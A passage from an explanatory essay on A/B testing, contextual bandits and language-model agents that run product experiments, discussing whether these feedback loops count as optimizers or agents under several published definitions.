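| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
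| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column follows from the threshold and the power. Take 1,000 tests at a company where 10% of ideas work. Of the 100 good ideas, 80 produce a significant win. Of the 900 ideas with no effect, about 22 (2.5%) also produce one by chance. So about 22 of the 102 apparent wins are false, a much larger share than the 5% threshold. Airbnb's search team uses a stricter threshold of 1% and repeats any test whose result falls between 1% and 10%, according to Kohavi's comment on the paper.

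Success rates aren't fully comparable between companies, because each counts wins differently. In the two Spotify divisions that run most of its tests, about 12% of tests produce a win. *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (Rydberg, 2026) repeats this figure for the company as a whole. Many of Spotify's tests only check that new infrastructure does no harm, which lowers the share of wins. Overall, 64% of its tests give a result clear enough to guide a decision, and many of those results favor not shipping the change.

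### How this compares with hill climbing

*Hill climbing* is one of the simplest optimization methods. A program starts from some solution, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. It gets stuck at a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change can improve, even if a very different solution would score much higher.

An experimentation platform does much the same with a product. In a year and a half, Airbnb's search team ran 250 tests, which together raised the conversion rate by 6%. At a success rate of 8%, about 20 changes succeeded, each adding 0.3% on average.

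A basic hill-climbing program makes changes at random, whereas a platform's changes come from people who know the product and have seen the results of earlier tests. This matters because almost any random edit to a website's code would break it. But people are poor at predicting which reasonable changes will win, so most of the knowledge about which ones help comes from the tests. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the winners of 50 past tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and a majority vote among them was no more accurate.

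At many companies, only about one idea in ten gets through testing, and the tests make mistakes. A test with 80% power misses one in five improvements of the size it was built to detect, and more of the smaller ones. Tests can also lead a company to keep a useless change. A program that can calculate its score exactly makes neither mistake. Companies can also ignore the score, and Sigerson and colleagues found that launch decisions often depend on costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture.

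An A/B test can evaluate a change of any size, so a team could test a complete redesign and jump to a distant part of the landscape. This is hard in practice because the redesign usually has only a few weeks to beat a version that years of tests have refined and that users are accustomed to. Spotify treats a falling win rate as a sign that a team may need bolder ideas, provided the tests remain informative. Managers can also ship a redesign that lowers the metric because they expect to improve it later, whereas a basic hill-climbing program would reject it.

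### Who makes the decision

People, a fixed rule or a bandit can choose the winning version. The table shows who does what in each arrangement.

| | People decide | A fixed rule decides | A bandit decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the versions | Staff | Staff or a language model | A list that staff set in advance |
| Split of users | Fixed | Fixed | Shifts toward the better version |
| Outcome | Staff weigh the results, then ship or drop the change | Software ships any change that meets the thresholds | The better version gradually gets most of the traffic |
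| How people can intervene | Overrule the result for any reason | Change the metrics or thresholds | Change the reward or the list |

Booking.com belongs in the first column because its departments make their own decisions. Spotify defines a win precisely enough that software could apply the definition without anyone reading the results. If the software also shipped every win, staff would influence the product only by proposing ideas and setting the metrics and thresholds.

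A bandit treats each version as an action and starts favoring the better one before the test is over. In the test of larger headlines, an even split shows the worse version to 277,500 readers, which loses the site about 555 clicks if the editor is right. A bandit would show many of those readers the better version instead. But it would measure the size of the improvement less precisely, because few readers would see the old version. With a 90/10 split, the site needs about 2.8 times as many readers in total to match the precision of an even split. A bandit therefore works well for choosing among headlines that will be gone by tomorrow, while an even split is better for a permanent change that the company also wants to check against guardrails.

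A bandit also can't create a version that isn't on its list. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) criticizes bandits and similar methods for mostly searching among options that someone has already defined. Several companies now use language models to write new versions.

### Language models that write and test changes

YouTube has automated most of the cycle for the model that ranks its videos. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Both use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offline agent writes changes to the ranking model's code, trains the new versions and scores them on recorded data. The online agent chooses the most promising versions, tests them on live traffic, collects the results and ends tests that look poor. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review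 the metrics at the end.

The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for a human workflow. The gains from individual changes are small, and the largest reported increase in YouTube's overall metric was 0.08%. However, the agents' improvements on average beat 64% of the launches engineers made by the traditional method in the previous six months.

One of the offline agent's jobs was to rewrite the reward used to train the ranking model. It added a signal for whether a user is actively engaging with the site, which raised the overall metric by 0.05%. The agent can therefore change what the ranking model learns to maximize, but people still choose the business metrics used to judge the change.

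Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, has published a more complete count of its failures. *AgentX* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which three automated workers proposed 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went live in A/B tests, and 10 did well enough to launch. The software labels each result "keep", "extend" or "discard". For a "keep", a change must produce a significant gain of at least a minimum size on its main metric without unacceptable harm elsewhere. Severe harm to a guardrail metric automatically blocks a launch, while moderate harm sends the decision to a person.

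Kuaishou's engineers still had better ideas. About 5.1% of theirs were good enough to launch, compared with 2.7% for AgentX. The system made up for this with volume, because each automated worker ran about 12 tests at a time and an engineer ran 1.5:

| Per week | AgentX worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Launchable changes | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Total gain in time spent in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |

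Dividing the second row by the first gives an average gain of about 0.06% per change for AgentX and 0.2% for an engineer. The engineers' successful changes were rarer, but their average gain was more than three times as large.

A/B Agent, also from Kuaishou, works on a single strategy through several rounds of live tests. After each round it gives the tested version $v$ a score,

$$U(v) = \sum_{\text{core}} w_j\,\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{guardrails}} w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k),$$

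where each $\Delta$ is the change in a metric, reduced if the result is uncertain, and each $w$ is that metric's importance. The second term subtracts a penalty for every guardrail that got worse, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. If a version does well, the agent tries nearby parameter values, much like hill climbing. If progress stalls or a guardrail suffers, it looks through the records of past tests for a different strategy, which gives it a way out of a local optimum. In a live deployment on Kuaishou's shopping videos, Jiang and colleagues report a 4.8% rise in gross sales value, with gains on every guardrail metric too.

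Other companies let agents search on recorded data and test on live traffic only at the end. At Meta, agents spent 31 days changing a model that ranks search suggestions. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, report that the agents completed 1,097 trials and accepted 325 of the changes, and that most of the improvement came early. Engineers then A/B tested the resulting model, which raised the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15 points) but also made the results slower to appear. The agents' score did not penalize this delay because it measured only how well the model predicted users' behavior.

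An earlier version of Meta's system rewarded accurate predictions of clicks, but the agents' apparent improvements didn't reliably carry over to real users. Engineers switched to a score that gave more weight to what users did after clicking, because this had matched live results more closely in past tests.

Offline search can also produce false progress. When a change scores well by luck and becomes the new baseline, later changes build on it, and the recorded best score never goes back down. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) call this the "KEEP ratchet" in *AutoLR*. At NetEase, the Chinese games company where they work, agents completed 1,586 evaluations for a gaming-community app. Engineers choose which of the resulting versions to test on live users, and each must pass a human review before it goes to everyone. Nine of these reviews documented gains in live tests.

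Agents tend to make small changes unless instructed otherwise. Wang and colleagues found that their agent would propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11, until they instructed it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. *AutoRSE* (2026), which evaluated three leading language models as recommendation engineers, likewise found that the models gained mostly from engineering refinements and rarely improved the core algorithm. But agents can make larger changes. Several of those made by Meta's agents altered the model's architecture, using published ideas that the team had never tried.

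Language models can also propose changes to what users see. A system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) analyzed data on web pages and predicted that forms would get more responses if they were horizontally centered and had a soft shadow. A large consumer brand tried this in a live A/B test, and the effect was highly significant.

When ideas are easier to produce, there is more competition for users to test them on. Spotify struggles to fit in all the tests its staff want, even though 58 teams ran 520 tests on its mobile home screen in one year. *AgentX* attributes 65% of idea rejections at Kuaishou to conflicts over settings, often because another experiment was already using the setting that the idea would have changed.

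## Which part of the system does the optimizing

Several parts of a system work together to raise a click rate. At MSN, a web server chose each article using a model produced by a separate learner, and engineers had decided what counted as a reward. On an experimentation platform, staff or language models propose changes, software measures their effects, and a person or a rule decides which changes to release. Whether any of these parts is an optimizer depends on how the term is defined.

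### Optimized and optimizing

Something can be very good at a job without optimizing anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would. The designer did the optimizing, and the cap is the result. Similarly, training gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the trained classifier generally does no optimizing when it labels a photo.

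Like the cap, a policy can produce a good result without optimizing. Suppose the news site prints "sports for the young, politics for the older" on a card, and an employee fills the top slot by following it. The card doesn't search for anything, but following it still gets a click rate of 9%, the highest of the four possible policies.

*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) describes the mistakes people make when they miss this difference. Behavior that a process has selected for an outcome needn't involve predicting that outcome, and it tends to carry over badly to new situations. The site wouldn't switch articles when readers' interests changed, though someone who saw how well the card worked might expect it to.

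### Three definitions

The terminology hasn't settled, as the research group Dovetail notes in its wiki. Three definitions are especially useful for bandits and A/B tests.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The space can consist of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things. Planning programs qualify because they search through plans, and learning algorithms because they search through settings of a model's parameters.

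*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by how the whole system behaves. Such a system tends to evolve toward a small set of states, the *target configuration set*, from anywhere within a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies, because it still ends up at the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed on the way. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify, because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

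Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A *selection* process, such as a program that searches for good neural network weights, can try any option, get a score for it and try again, and only its final output matters. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run and can't go back to try another path, so every decision along the way matters. Demski offers these as clusters of typical features, without a formal definition, and reads the definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues as covering only selection.

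### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five systems. The frozen click model predicts how likely a reader is to click an article, and nobody updates it. The served policy uses such a model to score about thirty articles and shows the one with the highest score.

| System | Does it search internally? | Does it return to a target? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen click model | No | No | Neither |
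| Served policy | Yes, among the articles | No | Selection inside, control outside |
| Served policy with its learner | Yes, among policies or weights too | Yes, if it keeps exploring | Both |
| Platform where people decide | Partly, if staff count as part of it | Yes, if staff count as part of it | Mostly selection |
| Platform that ships automatically | Yes, if it includes a source of proposals | Yes, if proposals keep coming | Mostly selection |

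The click model is clearly not an optimizing system. It takes in a reader and an article and returns a number, much as an image classifier returns a label. If someone corrupts one of its weights, the model does not correct it. Flint likewise counts a neural network that finds faces in photos as an AI system but not an optimizing system.

### Picking the best of thirty articles

A served policy that scores thirty articles and shows the one with the highest predicted click rate is running a search. The articles are the search space, and the predicted click rate is the objective. The policy is therefore an optimizer under the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019), even if nobody ever updates it again.

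The news server counts as an optimizer for much the same reason that Hubinger and colleagues describe the best chess and Go programs as optimizers. In both cases, engineers write the search by hand, and a trained model supplies the judgments that guide it. The news server's search is far smaller. If we measure a search by how many times it halves the space of options, picking one article out of thirty takes about five halvings. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with a search that nobody wrote, which training might produce inside a complex model. A linear click model only adds up weighted features, so it can't contain such a search.

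Which part does the optimizing can also depend on an engineering detail. Suppose a site has twenty groups of readers and ten articles. The server could score all ten articles on every visit, or an overnight job could find the best article for each group and store the answers in a table for the server to look up. Readers would see the same articles either way, but the server with the table wouldn't be searching. Scoring ten articles amounts to 3.3 halvings per visit, while filling in the table amounts to about 66, or 3.3 for each of the twenty groups, all done overnight.

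Under Flint's definition, however, the server that scores articles is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't reliably recover from disturbances. Suppose its code goes down the list, remembering the best article so far, and halfway through someone replaces the remembered article with a poor one. The code will still find the best article only if it is in the second half of the list. The square-root program would recover from such a change every time. If someone corrupts the click model, the server shows the wrong articles indefinitely.

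In Demski's terms, the server is a controller with a selection process inside it. It can score all thirty articles, but it shows each reader only one. Because the scores are based on predicted clicks, a server with a bad click model can find the highest-scoring article every time and still get few clicks.

### Acting once for each visitor

With the learner included, the system counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. It now consists of the server, the learner and the readers, and its target is any state in which each group sees the article it clicks most. If someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, the site shows poor articles for a while, but the learner corrects the weights as new clicks come in.

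This recovery depends on exploration. A site that never explores can get stuck after an unlucky start, so its basin of attraction is much smaller.

Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a different target, a property the essay calls *retargetability*. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, but a bandit is highly so. If an engineer makes each click count as −1 instead of 1, the same code learns to show the articles that readers ignore.

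Bandits are hard to classify as either selection or control. In the standard bandit problem, showing an article today doesn't change how good it will be tomorrow, which is typical of selection. But Demski classifies the problem as control because every choice counts, including those made to gain information.

The learner can also use the log to compare a billion policies without showing anyone anything. A contextual bandit therefore performs control when it acts, once for each visitor, and selection when it compares policies across visitors. Demski considers the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, which fits the bandit well.

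### Platforms and their staff

When people decide what to launch, an experimentation platform only scores versions of the product, while its staff create them and choose among them. Together, the platform and staff form a system that searches for versions that score well. This system also recovers from disturbances, such as when a bug cuts revenue, an alarm goes off, and engineers fix the bug. The system's objective is only partly explicit, because launch decisions often depend on costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

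Automatic shipping makes the objective explicit, since a change ships whenever it meets the thresholds. But the shipping rule is only a filter, which Demski treats as the most basic form of selection, limited because it makes a single pass. Natural selection achieves much more by repeating the process on new variants. A platform needs people or language models to supply those variants, and the product stops changing if they stop supplying them.

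It may be a mistake to ask which of these parts does the optimizing. Flint discusses a similar puzzle about a person trying to make money. The person couldn't do it without a liver, but it would be absurd to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that such systems don't always divide into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized.

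### From the learner to the whole system

A bandit divides more cleanly than a platform, which makes the following argument attractive:

1. The learner is an optimizer.
2. The learner is part of the deployed system.
3. Therefore, the deployed system is an optimizer.

If the argument works, it shows a real difference between bandits and most trained models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's outputs no longer depend on its training objective once training ends, so changing that objective afterward has no effect on the model. A bandit continues training during use. If MSN's engineers had changed the reward from clicks to minutes spent reading, readers would soon have seen different articles.

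### Whether estimation is optimization

One objection is that the learner only estimates click rates. On the two-article site, LinUCB's formulas reduce to dividing one count by another, which doesn't look like a search.

The result of that division is also the solution to an optimization problem. If $n$ young readers have seen the article and their rewards were $r_1, \dots, r_n$, ridge regression chooses the estimate $\theta$ that minimizes

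$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\theta)^2+\theta^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum r_i$, which is the number of clicks divided by $n+1$. With 10 clicks from 99 readers, $\theta$ is 0.10.

A program can get this answer by dividing 10 by 100. It can also use *gradient descent*, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the total. Only gradient descent clearly involves a search. The Decision Service adjusted its weights step by step, while LinUCB calculates them with a formula. A strict reading of the definition would therefore count the Decision Service's learner as an optimizer but not LinUCB's, although they do the same job. A commenter on Douglas's essay objects that even gradient descent isn't selection, because it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replies that it chooses among all the possible small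 steps.

A stronger objection is that a regression minimizes prediction error, which is different from maximizing clicks. Suppose the learner knows the true click rates of young readers, 10% for sports and 4% for politics. Its average squared error is then $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ on visits that show sports and $0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.038$ on visits that show politics. Its error would be lower if the site showed young readers only politics, because it is easier to predict whether a reader will click when clicks are rarer. Clicks go up because the server shows the article with the highest predicted click rate.

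Some learners optimize clicks more directly. Agarwal and colleagues describe a learner that searches a class of policies for the one with the highest estimated reward. This learner optimizes clicks, or at least its estimate of them.

The objection about estimation also matters less than it seems to. In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Skalse (2019) distinguishes systems that run an optimization algorithm from systems that push their environment in a particular direction. A program that solves equations about factory schedules may be an optimizer only in the first sense. A simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of values runs no internal optimization algorithm, in Skalse's view, but it comes to push its environment systematically in one direction. A bandit that tallies clicks for each article and group is much like this. Even if its learner only does arithmetic, the site as a whole can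 still be an optimizer in the second sense.

### Whether the learner is part of the product

The Decision Service's learner ran continuously, and its models went live without human approval. Agarwal and colleagues found that several other platforms supported bandit learning but didn't deploy the learned policies automatically. In 2019, more than three years after MSN started training a linear model on live traffic, Demski wrote that a website probably wouldn't want to train a neural network in live code, because training can make performance much worse before it gets better.

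The boundary is harder to draw when updates are less frequent. Target retrains its bandit once a day, and many companies retrain other models every few months. If a daily update makes the learner part of the product, it is hard to say why a yearly update wouldn't.

It is more useful to ask whether updates reach users without a human decision, because people can stop or redirect a process that waits for their approval. By that standard, a platform that ships updates automatically contains its own optimizer, while a platform where people decide what ships contains one only if those people count as part of the platform. One can also define the learner as separate from what it updates, but this doesn't change how the loop affects users. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI agents that improve through feedback, treats the optimizer and the agent it refines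 as separate components of the loop.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. In the Apprentice mode of Microsoft's Personalizer, the learner trained on real users' responses inside a live product, but the customer's existing system still made every choice. The learner was an optimizer and part of the deployed system, yet it didn't influence what users saw. A site's database may also search for the fastest way to answer a query, but that doesn't make the site an optimizer of anything its readers would notice.

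The argument also needs the premise that the learner's output determines what later users see and that their responses feed back into the learner. An ordinary bandit satisfies this premise, so the deployed system optimizes the reward recorded in the log. Flint's definition leads to the same conclusion without any premises about parts, because it applies to the whole loop.

### Stopping the updates

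Suppose the news site switches off its learner at noon. At 12:01, readers see the same articles they would have seen with it on. The server still searches through thirty articles, so it is still an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But nothing will correct a corrupted weight, so by Flint's definition the site stopped being an optimizing system at noon. Readers would notice a difference only later, as articles and interests changed. At MSN, a frozen policy was getting less than half the click rate of an up-to-date one by the third day.

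A wiki entry by Yudkowsky (2026), *Optimization*, suggests another way to describe the change. It treats optimization as a viewpoint that is useful when supposing that something is steering a process toward a target makes the process easier to predict. For example, it is easier to predict that a strong chess program will win than to predict its moves. Similarly, nobody at MSN could have named the next week's top story, but with the learner running they could expect it to draw more clicks than the editors' choice. With the learner off, that prediction would fail within days, and looking at the weights would be a better way to predict what the site would show.

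### Reversing what readers like

Now suppose that the learner stays on and readers' tastes reverse overnight. Young readers click sports 4% of the time and politics 10%, while older readers click sports 8% and politics 5%. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build a definition of agency on whether a system would adapt to this kind of change. They find that the answer can depend on whether the process that created the system counts as part of it. For the two-article site, with 20% exploration in the bandit, the click rates are these:

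| System | Before | Just after | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served policy without a learner | 9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Served policy with its learner | 8.55% | 4.95% | 8.55% |
| Platform that chose sports for everyone | 7.5% | 6% | 7.5%, if someone proposes politics |

The frozen policy goes from being the best of the four possible policies to being the worst. The bandit recovers, but how quickly depends on how it treats old data. Suppose its learner averages everything it has ever seen, and that $N$ young readers visited before the reversal and $M$ have visited since. Until the site switches, nine in ten of them see sports. The average click rates, in percent, are then

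$$\text{sports: } \frac{10N+4M}{N+M} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{politics: } \frac{4N+10M}{N+M}.$$

They become equal when $M = N$. After a year of steady traffic and stable tastes, the site would need another year to change its choice for young readers. A learner that used only the last two days of data would switch after about one day. MSN reset the learning rate daily for the same purpose.

Whether the bandit has returned to its target depends on how we describe the target. The system returns if the target is "each group sees the article it clicks most", but the reversal drives it away permanently if the target is "young readers see sports".

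An experimentation platform may take longer to respond, because it doesn't automatically repeat old tests. Sports won its original test against politics by 7.5% to 6%, and the reversal swaps those figures. Staff would probably notice the one-fifth fall in the click rate, and a new test would need fewer than 10,000 readers to detect the difference. With automatic shipping, politics would go live as soon as the test ended, but a person or a language model would first have to propose the test.

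## Whether these loops count as agents

When readers' tastes reverse, a bandit keeps trying articles until its click rate recovers, much as a person drops an approach that has stopped working. Whether this makes it an agent depends on what agency requires. Philosophers have traditionally tied agency to intentional action, which beliefs and desires explain, and a bandit has nothing that is clearly a belief or a desire. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings that can't act intentionally also seem capable of genuine agency. Several researchers have proposed less demanding definitions that could apply to software, and these give different answers for bandits and experimentation platforms.

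### Adapting when readers change

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

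On the news site, a reversal of tastes is a change of this kind. The live bandit passes the test by itself, because it switches articles and its click rate recovers. The frozen policy fails, because it keeps showing sports to young readers. It passes only if its training counts as part of the system, since retraining it after the reversal would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues treat most policies produced by reinforcement learning the same way. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

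The test compares the system's settled behavior before and after the change, because the system must have a chance to learn about it. A single young reader clicking on politics shouldn't alter anything. By this standard, a learner that averages a year of past clicks is still an agent, although its behavior would take another year to fully reflect the change.

The same method can identify a system's goal. Suppose the site earns advertising revenue from clicks, and an engineer changes it so that clicks no longer bring in money. An agent whose only goal was revenue would stop following readers' tastes. The bandit would carry on as before, so revenue isn't its goal. Now suppose the site starts logging random numbers in place of clicks. The bandit would stop following readers' tastes, because the log would no longer reflect them. Strictly, then, its goal is the logged reward, and clicks are only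 a means to it.

Some learners fail the test even though they adapt. In Personalizer's Apprentice mode, the model's own choices affected nobody, yet its preferred articles would still have changed if readers' tastes had reversed. For Kenton and colleagues, a system that keeps adapting when its output has no effect isn't adapting for the sake of a result, so the model in this mode isn't an agent. By contrast, if readers responded the same way whatever a live bandit showed them, every article would get the same click rate, and the bandit would have no basis for following anyone's tastes.

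A bandit can also count as two agents. Kenton and colleagues analyze a system in which a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is accurate prediction, and the actor's goal is a high rating. A learner that predicts clicks and a server that shows the top-scoring article fit this description closely. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, since the influence comes from the two parts together. If the analyst models only articles and clicks, leaving out the predictions, the pair counts as a single agent that pursues clicks.

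### Choosing for the sake of later visits

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that agency requires learning. On this view, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good is an agent, since it has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings. Butlin finds this standard too easy to meet, because the image classifier AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when shown pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

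Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. It must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

An example shows what this involves. Suppose a young reader will visit the site twice. A sports story has a 10% chance of a click on each visit. An article explaining the rules of a sport has only a 4% chance, but a reader who has seen it has a 20% chance of clicking a sports story next time. *Q-learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in context $x$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

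$$r + \gamma\, Q(x', a') - Q(x, a),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $Q(x',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the next context, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of the explainer settles at $0.04 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.22$ and that of the sports story at $0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.19$. Q-learning shows the explainer first. A contextual bandit has no middle term, so it compares 0.04 with 0.10 and shows the sports story.

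In Butlin's terms, Q-learning produces an agent here because it shows the explainer for the sake of the second visit. The bandit learns which article gets the most clicks, but it doesn't learn to exploit the effect of one showing on the next visit, and the standard bandit problem has no such effect.

Real readers do change, so Butlin's reason for the verdict doesn't apply to them. But the verdict mostly survives, because the condition also concerns the learning process. In the example above, the explainer changes the reader, but a bandit's learning doesn't take that change into account. By this account, having readers who change doesn't make a one-step learner any more of an agent.

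The verdict could be different if the reward covers a longer period. The reward for Dream11's bandit included long-term retention, so a recommendation could get credit for something the user did much later. Butlin counts a method called Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, although it never represents which situations its actions lead to. It adds up the reward that follows each action and favors the actions with the highest totals. A bandit with a retention reward is closer to Monte Carlo control than to the textbook bandit.

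A/B tests may come closer still. A test keeps each user on the same version for days or weeks, so a count of visits includes any effect of early visits on later ones. If the explainer and the sports story were two versions of the site, a test that counted clicks over both visits would favor the explainer, by 24 clicks per hundred readers to 20. An experimentation platform can therefore satisfy Butlin's condition even when the bandit running on the same page doesn't.

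Exploration makes the case against bandits less clear. When LinUCB shows politics to a young reader although sports has the better record, it gives up clicks now for information that will improve its later choices, which looks instrumental. However, showing politics changes the learner's records, not the next visitor, and Butlin notes that learning quickly which option pays best doesn't depend on outputs affecting later inputs. The bandit also didn't learn to explore, because engineers wrote the bonus into the algorithm. Butlin makes a similar point about a robot programmed to get through a particular maze, whose steps are instrumental but not learned. This second objection seems stronger than the first, because it isn't obvious why a sacrifice for later rewards should count as instrumental only if the benefit comes through the environment.

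Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems as well as the live bandit. Suppose engineers train a game-playing program by reinforcement learning and then switch off its learning. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is no longer an agent unless its training counts as part of it. Butlin would still call it an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of learning. Butlin's view implies that if someone trained a second program to copy the first one's moves exactly, the first would be an agent and the copy wouldn't, even though no opponent could tell them apart.

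On Butlin's account, a bandit has a function, which is less than a goal. The heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for this effect, but pumping blood is not the heart's goal. Similarly, learning preserves a bandit's weights because they bring in clicks, so the weights have the function of getting clicks. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), distinguishes more demanding forms of agency. It argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. A contextual bandit can't search ahead in this way because it has no model of how one visit leads to the next.

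### Modeling the results of one's actions

In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) require much less of an agent. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that achieve its goals, and gathers information to update the model. Their main example is a recommender system that tries to maximize its click-through rate, and they list bandit algorithms among the methods such agents use to learn.

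In the simplified model, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On the news site, a click is worth 1 and no click is worth 0, so an article's expected utility is its predicted click rate, and an agent would show the top-scoring article. A live bandit meets the whole definition, but the frozen policy meets only part of it, because it still uses its model but no longer updates it.

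Burr and colleagues describe A/B tests as a way for a designer to tune an agent's model, as Google did when it tested 41 shades of blue for its links. A platform where people make the decisions is therefore a tool for building agents rather than an agent itself.

According to a more recent paper, *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. These are models of what would happen, or would have happened, if it acted differently. Inverse propensity scoring seems to do this, because it estimates the reward that a policy would have earned if it had run.

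The estimate may not count as a counterfactual model, for two reasons. It is an average over many readers, so it doesn't show what a particular older reader who saw sports would have done if shown politics. It is also only a weighted average of past rewards, so it doesn't represent why people click and provides no prediction for an article the site has never shown. If such an average is enough for a counterfactual model, an analyst's spreadsheet could contain one too, although a spreadsheet takes no actions. On balance, a live bandit probably still qualifies as an agent, because *Agency as a functional kind* presents its definition as deliberately flexible and meant to cover artificial agents.

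The served policy may be an even better candidate for agency than the learner. It predicts how the reader would respond to each of thirty articles and compares the predictions to choose one, even after the learner has stopped. A server that looks up its choices in a table wouldn't qualify, because it makes no such predictions, even if it showed each reader the same article the policy would.

### Whether a goal helps to predict what the system does

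In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, an observer takes the *intentional stance* toward something by predicting its behavior as that of a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is justified when it works better than the alternatives. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) similarly describes attributions of agency as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power.

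Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a *device*, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an *agent*, by naming a goal and assuming that the system pursues it fairly well. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed behavior, and the observer starts out undecided, then Bayes' rule gives

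$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

In one version, a description that takes $\ell$ bits to write down starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter descriptions have an advantage.

Suppose a site has twenty groups of readers and ten articles, and always shows each group its favorite. A device description of the site is a table that specifies one of the $10^{20}$ possible assignments, which takes about 66 bits. Suppose also that the goal description, "it maximizes clicks", takes 20 bits and that the observer already knows the click rates. Both descriptions predict the behavior perfectly, but the goal description is 46 bits shorter, which favors it by about 70 trillion to one. For a site with two groups and two articles, the table takes only 2 bits. The device description is now 18 bits shorter, which favors it by about 260,000 to one, although both sites choose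 articles in the same way.

The observer can also describe the site as a device by giving its code instead of a table. LinUCB's steps fit in a few lines, and together with the log, they predict every choice it makes. This makes a simple bandit a borderline case, because its mechanism can be described about as briefly as its goal. A large neural network is different. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in Go. Even without lookahead search, it is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list of weights.

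Kenton and colleagues object that this approach works badly when a system has few possible behaviors, and that it considers only what the system actually does. Suppose an editor has always shown sports to younger readers and politics to older ones out of habit. The site's behavior would fit the goal of maximizing clicks perfectly, but only by luck. We would never learn this from a longer record of the same behavior, but we would see it immediately if the two groups swapped tastes and the editor kept showing them the same topics.

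### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $k$ actions, the score is

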